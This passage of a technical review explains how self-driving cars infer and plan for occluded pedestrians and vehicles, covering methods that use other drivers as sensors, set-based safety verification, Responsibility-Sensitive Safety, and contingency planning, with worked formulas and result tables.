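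The researchers then simulated a car following in the next lane with its view blocked, and used these counts to fill in its map. They scored each map by its distance from the true one, with 0 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.169, compared with 1.085 for a standard map that ignored the other driver. However, a pedestrian appeared in half of the trials. Pedestrians would appear far less often on a real street, so the same braking would more often be a false alarm.

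They also tested the idea on 346 video clips of real encounters between drivers and pedestrians. The question was how much probability the method assigned to the pedestrian's true position, given only what the driver was doing:

| What the driver was doing | Probability at the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.064 |
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
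| Moving slowly at a steady speed | 0.027 |
| Moving fast at a steady speed | 0.002 |

A stopped car quadrupled the probability, while a braking car raised it by only a quarter. The last row is worrying because a pedestrian was present in every sample, yet when the driver was moving fast, the method cut the probability at the pedestrian's location by a factor of 32. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such samples and the lack of detail about the surroundings. More data would probably help, but some drivers will always pass pedestrians at speed.

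Sun and colleagues derive the probabilities by giving each possible action a penalty for closeness to others, delay and hard braking. They assume that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its penalty rises. If, with a pedestrian ahead, braking has a penalty of 1 and driving on has a penalty of 4, the probability of braking is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or 95%. On an empty road, where the penalties might be 3 for braking and 0 for driving on, it is 5%. The method learns the actual penalties from demonstrations of human driving, so it can estimate reactions even in situations where nobody has counted how often drivers react in a given way.

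They tested it in one simulated scene, much like the crossing above. When the human driver slowed for a hidden pedestrian, the ego vehicle's estimated probability that someone was crossing rose quickly, and it prepared to stop before it could detect her. A planner that ignored the clue failed to yield, although it braked hard once she came into view. With nobody crossing, the estimate stayed low and the ego vehicle kept its speed, while a planner that always assumed a pedestrian slowed down unnecessarily. The human driver in this scene always had a clear view, which is the most favourable case for the method.

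Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, go further and estimate where the hidden vehicles are and how they are moving. They model traffic as a game in which every driver wants to make progress, keep a distance from others and avoid hard manoeuvres. The solution is a set of paths that no driver could improve on by changing only their own. The software works backwards from the observed movements of the visible car to find the preferences and hidden paths that best explain them.

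In simulated crossings, the estimated paths of the hidden vehicles were typically within about 0.8 m of the true ones. The self-driving car also planned for the possibility that the hidden vehicles did not exist, and it stayed about 1 m farther from them than a car that ignored them. However, the method looks for a preset number of hidden vehicles, and the simulated drivers behaved much as the model assumes. A real driver may brake for a reason the model leaves out, such as reading a house number, and the software would still look for a hidden vehicle to explain the braking.

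### Ambiguous behaviour and real traffic

A driver's movement can have several explanations. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver at a steady speed, who may have an empty road ahead or may be following other cars. The paper's neural network takes one second of a driver's movement and produces several maps of the 20 by 30 m area ahead of the driver, each with a probability. It keeps the maps separate because an average of the two possibilities would show a half-occupied road, which matches neither. For steady drivers, the two most likely maps showed an open lane and a lane with traffic.

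The method then combines the maps from all visible drivers. It distinguishes squares where the drivers' behaviour gives conflicting evidence from squares where it gives none. The researchers tested this on recordings of a busy junction without traffic lights. In one case, a car waiting to turn left blocked the ego vehicle's view of oncoming traffic. The method correctly marked the hidden lane as occupied while the car waited, then marked it as free when the car began to turn.

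The new method classified 72.2% of all hidden squares correctly, against 68.2% for an extended version of Afolabi and colleagues' approach. But most hidden squares are empty, so these figures mostly reflect accuracy on empty ground. On occupied squares, the new method scored 66.0% and the older one 83.4%. A planner using the new method would therefore get fewer false alarms but miss more vehicles, and whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

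In *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (2022), Christianos, Karkus and colleagues tested whether such inferences improve the plan. A map of occupied squares doesn't show where a hidden road user will go next, so they added a second network that generates up to 1,000 possible paths out of the hidden area per scene. They gave these paths to an ordinary planner as if they were predictions for visible road users. In a reconstructed scene where a stopped truck hid a cyclist, the car passed 1.6 m farther away and slowed from 4 to 3.65 m/s.

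They also ran the planner on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. In 98% of the scenes, a planner that knew every hidden road user's real path chose the same plan as one that ignored hidden road users. The researchers used the real hidden paths to give each plan a penalty based on collision risk, effort and progress. Over all scenes, the penalty was 8.9% higher for their method than for the all-knowing planner, and only 0.3% higher for the planner that ignored hidden road users. In scenes where hidden road users mattered, it was 6.0% higher for their method and 8.0% higher for the planner that ignored them.

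The inference therefore helped where it was needed and made the plan worse nearly everywhere else. The test may understate the benefit, because one avoided collision has little effect on an average cost. It also shows why a clue needs to be specific, since a method that reacts even mildly to every occlusion makes the plan worse on every street.

### False alarms in newer systems

Later systems use the whole scene instead of one driver at a time, but false alarms remain a problem. SceneInformer, a 2024 network, places points every 1.5 m in the hidden area and estimates whether a road user is at each one. Because occupied points are rare, missing one counted 50 times as much as an ordinary error in training. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (*Don't double it*, 2026) found that fewer than 2 in 100 of the points SceneInformer marked as occupied were. Many of the errors were duplicates clustered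 around a real car, so the figure exaggerates the number of imaginary cars. The planner still has to deal with all the predicted paths.

The researchers' own network, MatchInformer, pairs each real road user with only one predicted point during training, which reduces the benefit of marking a whole area when the exact position is uncertain. They scored both networks on recorded Waymo traffic, allowing position errors of up to 2 m, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With the fewest artificial occlusions, MatchInformer scored 0.40 and SceneInformer 0.27. With the most, the scores were 0.28 and 0.18. MatchInformer did clearly better but was still far from reliable. In one scene the researchers show, both networks roughly located a hidden car that had been seen earlier, but missed a second car that had never been in view.

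In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, to describe the clues to hidden road users. They searched the nuScenes driving dataset for scenes in which revealing a hidden road user would most change the self-driving car's plan. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the hidden road user's type and position, and it described the evidence for it, which could be a partial view, light, the reactions of other road users or traces from earlier frames. They then trained smaller models to produce the same descriptions from the images alone.

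Training raised the average accuracy of one model with 3 billion parameters from 0.23 to 0.48, higher than that of an untrained model 24 times its size. When asked how urgent the hidden road user was, however, the best trained model scored 0.576, only slightly above the 0.548 that several models got, apparently by giving the same answer every time. Every test scene contained a hidden road user, so the test could not measure how often a model would wrongly report one on an empty street. Chahe and colleagues suggest running such a model alongside the main software only two to five times a second, so a car at 25 mph would travel between 2 and 6 m from one answer to the next.

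### When other drivers keep going

All of these methods can lower the planner's estimate of the chance that someone is hidden as well as raise it, and lowering it is riskier. If the self-driving car slows because another driver braked for a parking space, it loses a second or two. If it speeds up because another driver kept going, it may hit a pedestrian that driver had not noticed.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes two scenes in which a self-driving car wants to join a main road that is partly hidden by a building. In the first, a car on the main road slows to a rolling stop, so the self-driving car infers that something is coming from the hidden side and gives way. In the second, a car on the main road stays stopped for a long time. The self-driving car infers that a hidden vehicle must be blocking the stopped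 car's path, and turns into the gap in front of it. The researchers describe this as the only rational explanation for the stop, but the driver could also be letting a pedestrian cross in that gap.

Several drivers can also miss the same person. In the second row of the table, a driver notices a hidden person only half the time. If two such drivers pass without braking and have separate views, the probability that someone is there falls from 2% to 0.6%. If the same van blocks both views, the probability stays at 1.1%, where it was after the first driver, and more cars passing with the same blocked view would not lower it further.

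A driver may brake only because the car in front did, so a second braking car isn't always further evidence of a hidden road user. If each of two drivers' reactions suggests an 80% chance that a square is occupied, the combining rule that Itkina and colleagues use raises it to 92%. That is reasonable if both drivers can see the square, but if the second merely followed the first, the chance is still 80%. Their method also treats the drivers' reactions as independent when it ranks possible maps, because it multiplies their probabilities. To correct for this, the software would have to estimate what each driver can see, using the same rays it already traces from its own sensors.

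Sun and colleagues' planner can make the mistake worse because it sets any belief below a chosen threshold to zero and then ignores that possibility. A single inattentive driver could therefore remove a pedestrian from the plan. It would be safer to let a driver who keeps going lower the belief only to some minimum, and to let the ego vehicle's own sensors lower it further.

### Context as evidence

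Even before a car picks up any clue, the chance that someone is hidden varies greatly with place and time. A van outside a school at drop-off time is far more likely to hide a child than the same van at midnight. The Waymo collision in Santa Monica happened near a school at drop-off time.

Suppose the prior at drop-off is 20% instead of 2%, and a driver with a clear view behaves as in the first row of the table. If the driver brakes, the probability of a hidden person rises to 82%. If the driver keeps going, it falls to 2.6%, which is still higher than the 2% prior on the ordinary street.

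In a queue of cars letting passengers out, drivers might brake 60% of the time even with nobody in the road. Braking then raises the probability of a hidden road user only from 20% to 27%, so braking alone is almost useless to a planner here. The queue is a better clue, because any of the stopped cars may have a door about to open.

Software can get some context from maps and the time of day, and some from the scene. Koç and colleagues' estimate of whether a pedestrian will emerge is an early example. Chahe and colleagues' models can use details that aren't on maps. In one of their scenes, a long flatbed parked at the kerb hid all but 15% of a truck that was about to pull out of a construction gate. The gate made it plausible that the truck was leaving and not just parked.

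Networks also learn context that nobody labelled in their training data. Itkina and colleagues' network estimated that one steady driver probably had traffic ahead, and they suspected that it had learned how busy that part of the junction usually was. Such a pattern is useful at that junction but may be wrong at another. MatchInformer, by contrast, makes too little use of the road layout. In one parking-lot scene, it predicted that cars in the far lane would drive the same way as those in the near lane.

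On a quiet street with a single parked van, context may be the only clue. A child standing still behind the van produces no Doppler shift and almost no sound, and there is no other driver whose braking could reveal her. The planner has only the prior probability that someone is there, perhaps one in a thousand. It must either choose a speed based on that number or drive so that it can stop whether she is there or not.

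## What safety can be guaranteed when someone may step out?

A planner that does not rely on probabilities needs limits on what a hidden road user could do and a way to check a plan against everything within those limits. *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (Althoff and Magdici, 2016) develops such a check and explains that probabilities can show how likely a collision is but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is free of one.

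Set-based verification computes the reachable set of every phantom road user and accepts a plan only if the car could still carry out a fallback manoeuvre that avoids all of those sets. Orzechowski and colleagues applied it to occlusions in 2018. They argue that in most earlier systems, the car followed its intended path until the software noticed a risk, which could be too late. In their design, the car follows its intended path only as long as the software can prove that the path is safe.

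### Checking one plan

Every 0.1 s, the software looks for places where the edge of the field of view crosses a lane. It drops edges that don't matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route or those where traffic can only drive away. Keeping an unnecessary edge wastes some computing time, but the result is still safe.

At each remaining edge it places one phantom vehicle, whose position, heading and speed are ranges instead of single values. In the tests, the speed ranged from zero to 110% of the speed limit, and the heading was within 22.5° of the lane direction.

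The software then calculates the area each phantom could reach under each of two limits. The first is physical. After time t, a vehicle that can accelerate at up to a in any direction will be at most ½at² from where it would have been at constant velocity. With a = 10 m/s², that is 5 m after one second. The second limit is that the vehicle follows its lane and never exceeds the maximum speed. A vehicle that obeys both limits must be inside both areas, so the software keeps only their overlap.

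If the maximum speed is 15.4 m/s, the physical limit would allow a phantom to be 20.4 m past the edge of the occlusion after one second, but the lane limit allows only 15.4 m. The planner therefore treats the first 15.4 m as occupied at that moment, although a real car would fill only a few metres of it. The software also computes this occupied set for whole time steps instead of single instants, so that it does not miss a fast car crossing the ego vehicle's path between two checks.

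A candidate plan starts with 0.1 s of the desired motion and continues with a fallback manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, usually a standstill. The software accepts the plan if neither part touches a reachable set. Otherwise it changes the acceleration step by step towards the fallback and checks again. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the fallback it verified in the previous cycle.

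### Why the car always has a way out

These checks guarantee that the car has a safe fallback in every planning cycle. The proof is by induction, which establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next. A parked car has a safe fallback, which is to stay parked. Now suppose a moving car has a verified fallback. If the planner finds a new plan that passes the checks, they have confirmed that the car will still have a fallback 0.1 s later. If the planner finds none, the car follows the old fallback, and the rest of that manoeuvre is its fallback in the next cycle.

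The old fallback still works if a road user has come into view since the software checked it. The reachable sets used in that check covered every place a hidden road user could reach before the car stopped, and the fallback avoids all of them.

In a simple example, a car drives at 13 m/s towards the end of its view, where another car might be standing still. Nothing new comes into view as the moving car advances. It brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 16.9 m to stop.

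| Cycle | Clear road ahead | Road needed to keep going for 0.1 s and then stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 m | 18.2 m | Keeps its speed |
| 2 | 18.7 m | 18.2 m | Keeps its speed |
| 3 | 17.4 m | 18.2 m | Brakes |

In the third cycle, the car cannot keep its speed, but the fallback from the second cycle stops it half a metre before the end of its view. Waiting for the first cycle in which the car could no longer stop would have been too late.

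The fallback must also end in a state that remains safe. If the software checked only the next second, the car could pass every check and still end up too close to a wall to avoid it. *OcclusionCBF* describes an earlier planner, OA-MPC, that handles this by requiring every plan to end with the car stopped.

A car that has stopped in its own lane usually counts as safe. Stopping across another lane is not considered safe, so before the car enters a crossing lane, the software must verify that it can get through or merge in time. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) also uses a weaker standard, passive safety, which requires only that the car is stationary if a collision happens.

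Computing a plan also takes time, as Taş and Stiller (2018) point out in *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving*. If a plan takes effect after a delay, the next plan can change the car's motion only after two delays, so the car needs a safe option until then. In one of their simulations the delay was 0.75 s. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 21 m in the 1.5 s before the next plan could change its motion.

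### Blind junctions in simulation

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated three junctions based on real ones in Germany, using a car with a target speed of 9 m/s (20 mph). At the first, a container hid the main road until the car was about 2 m from joining it. Without phantoms, the car kept its speed for 2.1 s, then detected a vehicle and braked as hard as it could, but it would still have collided unless the other driver reacted. With phantoms, it slowed as soon as a plan failed the check, and it stopped to give way. If the main road had been empty, it could have continued after slowing to about 2.4 m/s (5 mph).

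In the second simulation, a house hid the crossing street, and the self-driving car had to slow down considerably even though nobody was coming. The researchers consider this appropriate because such junctions usually have at least a stop line, and the real junction has traffic lights. In the third simulation, a passing car hid more of the street, and the self-driving car slowed further. With tracking, it could have driven on earlier.

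The choice of fallback affects how often a plan fails. A car at 9 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 2.25 s, during which a phantom at 15.4 m/s covers 35 m. At a gentler 2 m/s², the car takes 4.5 s to stop and the phantom covers 69 m. A comfortable fallback therefore enlarges the reachable sets and makes the planner more cautious, while a harsh one lets the car drive faster but is unpleasant when used. In all three simulations, the car switched to its fallback even with no other moving vehicle to avoid, which the researchers attributed to their simple planner.

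Taş and Stiller assumed that a stationary vehicle, perhaps the end of a traffic jam, could be just beyond the car's view. On an open road with a limited view, their simulated car drove at 9.69 m/s (35 km/h), below its desired speed of 13.89 m/s (50 km/h). At junctions, they placed a phantom vehicle at the edge of the view, driving exactly at the speed limit. If the car detected a vehicle, they assumed that a phantom was following the detected vehicle.

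The car slowed down less at a junction when its sensors had a longer range. Taş and Stiller note that a longer range would hardly help where buildings block the view. Their method also adds safety margins for errors in measured position and speed, so strictly speaking it offers a low probability of collision rather than a guarantee of safety.

These two methods cover only hidden vehicles. A car comes along a lane in a known direction, so the planner can often choose a safe speed without driving very slowly for long.

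### Traffic rules as limits

Koschi and Althoff extended the approach to hidden cyclists, pedestrians and stationary obstacles. They used traffic rules, based on the international convention on road traffic, to make the reachable sets smaller. Vehicles may not drive at more than 120% of the speed limit, take the right of way from others or merge directly in front of the ego vehicle. A phantom pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Engineers can allow for a person coming out of a door by adding the door to the map as another place where phantoms appear.

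Without such rules, the planner would have to allow for an oncoming driver turning across the self-driving car's path at any moment. When the researchers evaluated recordings from public roads, this happened in a few situations where the software didn't know who had the right of way. The reachable set of an oncoming vehicle then covered the self-driving car's lane, and the planner found no safe plan.

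When a visible road user breaks an assumption, the software can adjust it. If a pedestrian runs at 3 m/s, faster than assumed, the software raises her assumed maximum speed above 3 m/s and predicts her path again. It cannot do this for a phantom, a hypothetical road user hidden from view, because it has no speed to measure. If a child runs out faster than the assumed maximum, the software can detect this only once she is in view, and by then the fallback maneuver it had planned may no longer avoid her.

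The same recordings show how often people broke the assumptions. The data came from four drives along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich in 2019:

| Assumption | Limit | Share of detections that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's speed | 120% of the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Cyclist's speed | 12 m/s | 0.27% |
| Pedestrian's speed | 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Pedestrian's acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.91% |

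When a pedestrian exceeded the assumed speed limit, the software raised it to 3.39 m/s on average and 6.78 m/s at most. Most violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, so the table overstates how often people behave unexpectedly. Still, the pedestrian speed limit was broken about 28 times as often as the one for vehicles. In an earlier study of 400 recorded pedestrians, *Set-based prediction of pedestrians in urban environments considering formalized traffic rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018), the predicted areas always contained the pedestrians' actual paths.

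The drives did not test the method with a parked van blocking the car's view. The software assumed that nothing blocked the view within a rectangle 100 m long and 60 m wide around the car, and the researchers calculated the car's plans afterwards from the recordings. They also tested the whole loop with a real pedestrian in a car park. The pedestrian was visible, and a self-driving BMW travelling at 2 m/s stopped in front of the person and drove on once the person had walked away.

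### Collisions the car would not cause

No driver can rule out every collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway, for example, could be hit by any of them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, therefore aimed for a car that never causes an accident. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* sets out their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

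"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" also proposes an alternative to proving safety by mileage. It puts the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

RSS states five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way unless others give it. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

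The first rule shows how this works. Let the rear car travel at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car responds after ρ seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to a_acc, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The safe distance is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If both cars drive at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), with ρ = 0.3 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 9.5 m. It would be 17.4 m if the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly.

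The proof is again an induction. Before the rear car can hit the front car, the distance between them has to fall below the safe distance. At that moment, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop. If it responds as the rule requires, it either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision. The proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than b_max. The Mobileye researchers want regulators to set these values, because cautious values make the model's assumptions hold more often but slow traffic.

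Under the rule for limited visibility, a car must assume that any hidden position could contain a road user moving at any speed, unless that would be unreasonable. A situation is unreasonable if the hidden road user's speed is outside the limits for that place, or if it could only have arisen because somebody had already broken the rules. Once the road user is in view, the car must respond as it would to anyone else.

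The paper lists a child behind a parked car among its examples of occlusion. It limits the sideways speed the car must expect of her, so the car may assume she won't step out into its path. If she does, the car must still brake, but it doesn't break the rule if it can't stop in time.

According to Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019), a car should expect pedestrians to jump into the road near a school or in a residential neighbourhood, but need not on a main thoroughfare. The same rule can therefore require a car to slow down on one street and not on another, depending on the limits chosen for each.

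### Guaranteeing safety or assigning blame

Guaranteeing that a car will never collide with anyone is different from guaranteeing that it will never be to blame for a collision. In an example from Mobileye researchers, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. If she steps out when the car is far enough away to stop, it must brake and let her pass. If she steps out too late for it to stop, the car hits her but is not responsible. The second guarantee therefore allows the car to approach at normal speed, and such a collision does not violate it.

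When road users' views are blocked, a collision can happen without either party being at fault. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the rear car hits that vehicle. The rear driver could reasonably assume that the front driver was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The front driver broke the rules but was not in the collision. The researchers prove that no such collision can happen if everyone follows the rules, including the rule not to cause an unreasonable situation. For a pedestrian, that means not running out from behind a parked car.

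Koschi and Althoff make a similar promise, which they call legal safety. They acknowledge the objection that people do not always behave acceptably, but argue that a guarantee that assumes legal behavior is better than none, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. This argument is persuasive for drivers at a junction, who know the rules and rarely drive far above the speed limit. It is less so for young children, because they may not know the rules and the car most needs to handle the case where they break them.

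Mobileye defends its choice with the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. The safest car would drive so slowly that it could stop even for a child who shot out on a fast electric bike. But it would block the street, and no human drives that way. The company concludes that regulators should define how much risk is reasonable.

### Which behaviour is foreseeable?

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has tried to settle part of this question with IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out a minimum list of foreseeable behaviour. IEEE published it in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022) and amended it in 2025. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) discusses whether a car should expect others to jump sideways into the road at a moment's notice, or only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The standard takes the second approach.

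The standard's developers asked how fast a car should assume a hidden pedestrian could be moving, according to the slides *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020). The standard leaves such numbers to engineers, and a separate 2024 guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose and check them. According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

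All of these guarantees have the form "if these assumptions hold, then the car will not cause a collision". They differ in their assumptions:

| Method | Hidden road users | Speed limits | Behaviour | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orzechowski and colleagues | Vehicles | 110% of the speed limit | Vehicles respect right of way and don't reverse | Perfect within 50 m, except in occlusions |
| Taş and Stiller | Vehicles | The speed limit | Between junctions, nobody enters the lane from the side | No missed vehicles within a set range; errors in position and speed follow a known distribution |
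| Koschi and Althoff | Vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, obstacles | 120% of the speed limit for vehicles, 12 m/s for cyclists, 2 m/s for pedestrians | Road users follow the formalised traffic rules | No missed road users in the field of view; measurement errors have known limits |
| RSS | All road users | Set for each place | Nobody causes an unreasonable situation | The model assumes correct perception; Mobileye tests perception separately |

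The perception column matters as much as the others. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect everyone. If the detector misses a cyclist in that area, the software places no phantom there and the proof does not cover the cyclist. Nyberg and colleagues likewise note that their proposed safety margins for imperfect sensors preserve the guarantee only if the enlarged hidden area contains every hidden road user. Tracking what was visible earlier makes the reachable sets smaller and keeps the guarantee, as long as the earlier observations were correct.

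### Why pedestrians break the worst-case approach

For pedestrians among parked cars, the difficulty remains even with perfect perception. The earlier example of a child who comes into view one metre from the car's path leads to a general speed limit. Suppose a pedestrian appears at a sideways distance w from the path and walks straight towards it at speed u, reaching it after w/u seconds. The car travels at speed v, needs t seconds to begin braking and then decelerates at a rate a. Let x be the distance from the front of the car to the line along which she is walking.

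The car can stop before her line if x is at least vt + v²/(2a). Its front can pass her line before she reaches the path if x is at most v·w/u. She may appear at any moment, so x could be anything. The car is certain to manage one or the other only if the two ranges meet, with no gap between them:

v·w/u ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest speed at which this holds:

v ≤ 2a(w/u − t)

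With a = 6 m/s², t = 0.3 s and w = 1 m, the limit is 4.4 m/s (10 mph) for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s. For a child running at 3 m/s, it is 0.4 m/s, less than half a metre per second. The distance w is roughly the gap between the side of the parked van and the side of the passing car, so a wider gap helps:

| Sideways distance w | Walking, 1.5 m/s | Walking fast, 2 m/s | Running, 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
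| 0.5 m | 0.4 m/s (1 mph) | No safe speed | No safe speed |
| 1 m | 4.4 m/s (10 mph) | 2.4 m/s (5 mph) | 0.4 m/s (1 mph) |
| 1.5 m | 8.4 m/s (19 mph) | 5.4 m/s (12 mph) | 2.4 m/s (5 mph) |
| 2 m | 12.4 m/s (28 mph) | 8.4 m/s (19 mph) | 4.4 m/s (10 mph) |
| 3 m | 20.4 m/s (46 mph) | 14.4 m/s (32 mph) | 8.4 m/s (19 mph) |

Where the table gives no safe speed, the pedestrian reaches the car's path before the brakes start to slow the car. This happens when a runner starts less than 0.9 m from the path.

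Even if the car could react instantly, its speed limit for a runner 1 m away would rise only from 0.4 m/s to 4 m/s (9 mph). To drive at 25 mph past a possible runner with its original reaction time, it would need a gap of 3.7 m, which is wider than many city lanes. For a possible walker, it would need 1.9 m.

The limit also applies wherever someone might step out, so on a street lined with parked cars it applies along the whole length. A 100 m stretch takes 9 s at 25 mph, 23 s at 4.4 m/s and more than four minutes at 0.4 m/s. A planner could allow a higher speed by assuming that hidden pedestrians only walk. But with Koschi and Althoff's assumed maximum of 2 m/s for pedestrians, the car could still go only about 5 mph at a gap of 1 m, and the assumption would not protect a child who ran.

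Even if the car obeys the limit, someone who steps out could run into its side. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), that person would be responsible for the collision if the car had entered their path far enough ahead of them.

Protecting her from the side of a moving car as well requires a stricter limit. The car must either stop by the time she could touch it or get completely past her first. Stopping takes t + v/a seconds, which must be no longer than w/u, so v can be at most a(w/u − t). That is half the earlier limit, or 2.2 m/s for the walker and 0.2 m/s for the runner. Getting past first is impossible at any speed for a car 5 m long unless she needs at least 1.6 s to reach its path, which means a gap of at least 2.4 m for the walker and 4.8 m for the runner.

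## How can the car slow down less and keep the guarantee?

The speed limits for passing a parked van already assume that the car can react once someone steps out. Many planners ignore this and use only what the sensors detect now to search for a path that avoids the whole reachable set for the next few seconds.

*OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner that assumes pedestrians could set off from any point along the edge of an occlusion, at top speed and in any direction. The regions they could reach grow with each step of the plan, and the car has to stay out of all of them. Every plan ends in a stop, but in normal driving the car replans before it reaches that stop.

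Wang, Jia and colleagues tested this planner at their simulated crossing, where a truck hid the pedestrians. The car took 29.2 s, about as long as with a controller that always stopped at the crossing (28.8 s). It also collided in 10% of the trials, which the researchers attribute to an inexact model of the car's motion, and this kind of guarantee holds only if the car moves as the software expects.

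### Leaving the decision until the car can see

Often the car doesn't need to know yet whether someone is there. Suppose it drives at 8 m/s towards a one-lane cross street 30 m ahead. A building hides the part of that street more than 20 m from the crossing, and cars there may drive at up to 13 m/s. The self-driving car reaches the street in 3.75 s, but a hidden car could be there in about 1.5 s. If the planner assumes that it will learn nothing new, it finds no safe time to cross and plans a stop.

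With a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 5 m/s², however, the car can stop within 8 m, so it can keep its speed for another 22 m. By then it might have a view of 40 m along the street. From that point it needs 2.1 s to reach the street, cross its 4 m width and get its full 5 m length out of the way, while a car that is still hidden needs at least 3.1 s to arrive. The self-driving car can therefore cross without slowing down if the visible stretch is empty, and it can still stop if a car is coming.

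The pessimistic planner also updates its plan as the view opens up, but by then the car has been braking, and a slow car takes longer to cross. If the car stops 1 m short of the street and then accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs 3.2 s to clear it. That is too long for a 40 m view, so the car has to stay where it is.

Contingency planning lets the car slow down less because the car needs a safe response to each thing it might observe, rather than one path that is safe against all of them at once.

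### A tree of possible drives

Nyberg and colleagues turn this idea into a planner that builds a tree of possible drives, starting from the car's current position, speed and acceleration. It generates many short motions from that starting point, then many more from the end of each, until the branches reach 5 s ahead. The planner keeps a branch only if the branch meets two conditions, which the researchers call "hope" and "prepare".

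The hope condition requires that the branch not lead to a collision in the likely future, in which visible road users follow their predicted paths and nobody comes out of an occlusion. The prepare condition covers everything else that could happen. It requires that, from the end of the branch, the car can still carry out its fallback manoeuvre without touching the reachable set of any road user, visible or hidden.

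For this second check, the planner works out the hidden area from the view the car would have at the end of the branch. If a branch takes the car 10 m forward and nobody has appeared by then, the newly visible road is empty and the reachable set starts beyond it. If someone does appear, the car abandons the branch and brakes.

The first step needs a stricter check because the car will carry it out before it can replan. The planner tests this step, and the fallback after it, against everything any road user could do from now on, without assuming that later observations will rule anything out. This check preserves the inductive proof for set-based planners, because the car still has the previous cycle's fallback if no branch passes.

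The planner tries 128 motions from each point in a five-level tree, which would produce about 34 billion branches without pruning. At each level, it therefore sorts the end points into 32 speed ranges and keeps only the branch with the lowest penalty in each, so it considers at most about 16,500 motions. The penalty rises with jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and with the difference from the target speed. The planner can also postpone the slow reachable-set checks until it prunes, which avoids checking motions it would discard anyway. The remaining branch with the lowest penalty becomes the plan.

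### What the tree changes at the crest

The researchers tested the new planner on the simulated crest where a safety filter alone had made the car brake hard even on an empty road. The car started at 14 m/s, and the distance it could see ahead fell to 15 m over the first 35 m of road. With the study's values for delay and braking, a car that can see 15 m ahead can drive no faster than 11.3 m/s (25 mph) and still stop in time.

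The filter did nothing for the first 2 s. The car's view shrinks to 25.5 m, the stopping distance from the target speed of 15 m/s, about 10 m before the point where the view is shortest. A car that waits until then must brake at close to the limit of 5 m/s², while one that starts slowing at once can lose the same speed at about 1 m/s². The new planner slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene. With a stationary car behind the crest, the planner stopped the car in time.

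The tree does not let the car cross the crest any faster, because the 15 m view sets the same speed limit for every planner that keeps the guarantee. It does let the car slow down more smoothly there, which also gives a driver behind more warning. The tree saves time at junctions like the one in the example, where the view opens up before the car has to decide.

The test leaves out most of what makes a city street hard to drive on. The car stays in a single lane and chooses only its speed. Other vehicles can only be ahead of it in that lane, and there are no pedestrians or cross traffic. The software has perfect perception and knows in advance how the crest will shorten its view. The test covers one scenario, with and without a stationary car. The researchers say the approach could extend to steering, and they want to plan for several possible futures, weighted by probability, instead of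 the single hoped-for one.

The planner also scores each branch only for the future in which nobody appears. It therefore doesn't penalize a plan for needing an emergency stop rather than gentle braking if someone does appear, provided both plans are safe.

### Safe first, then comfortable

*Safe but not Overcautious Motion Planning under Occlusions and Limited Sensor Range* (Naumann, Königshof and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a way to take that difference into account. Its planner keeps a hard safety limit based on the worst case, a vehicle just beyond the edge of the view, and uses probabilities only to decide how to drive within that limit. *Probabilistic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Naumann, 2020) describes a fuller version.

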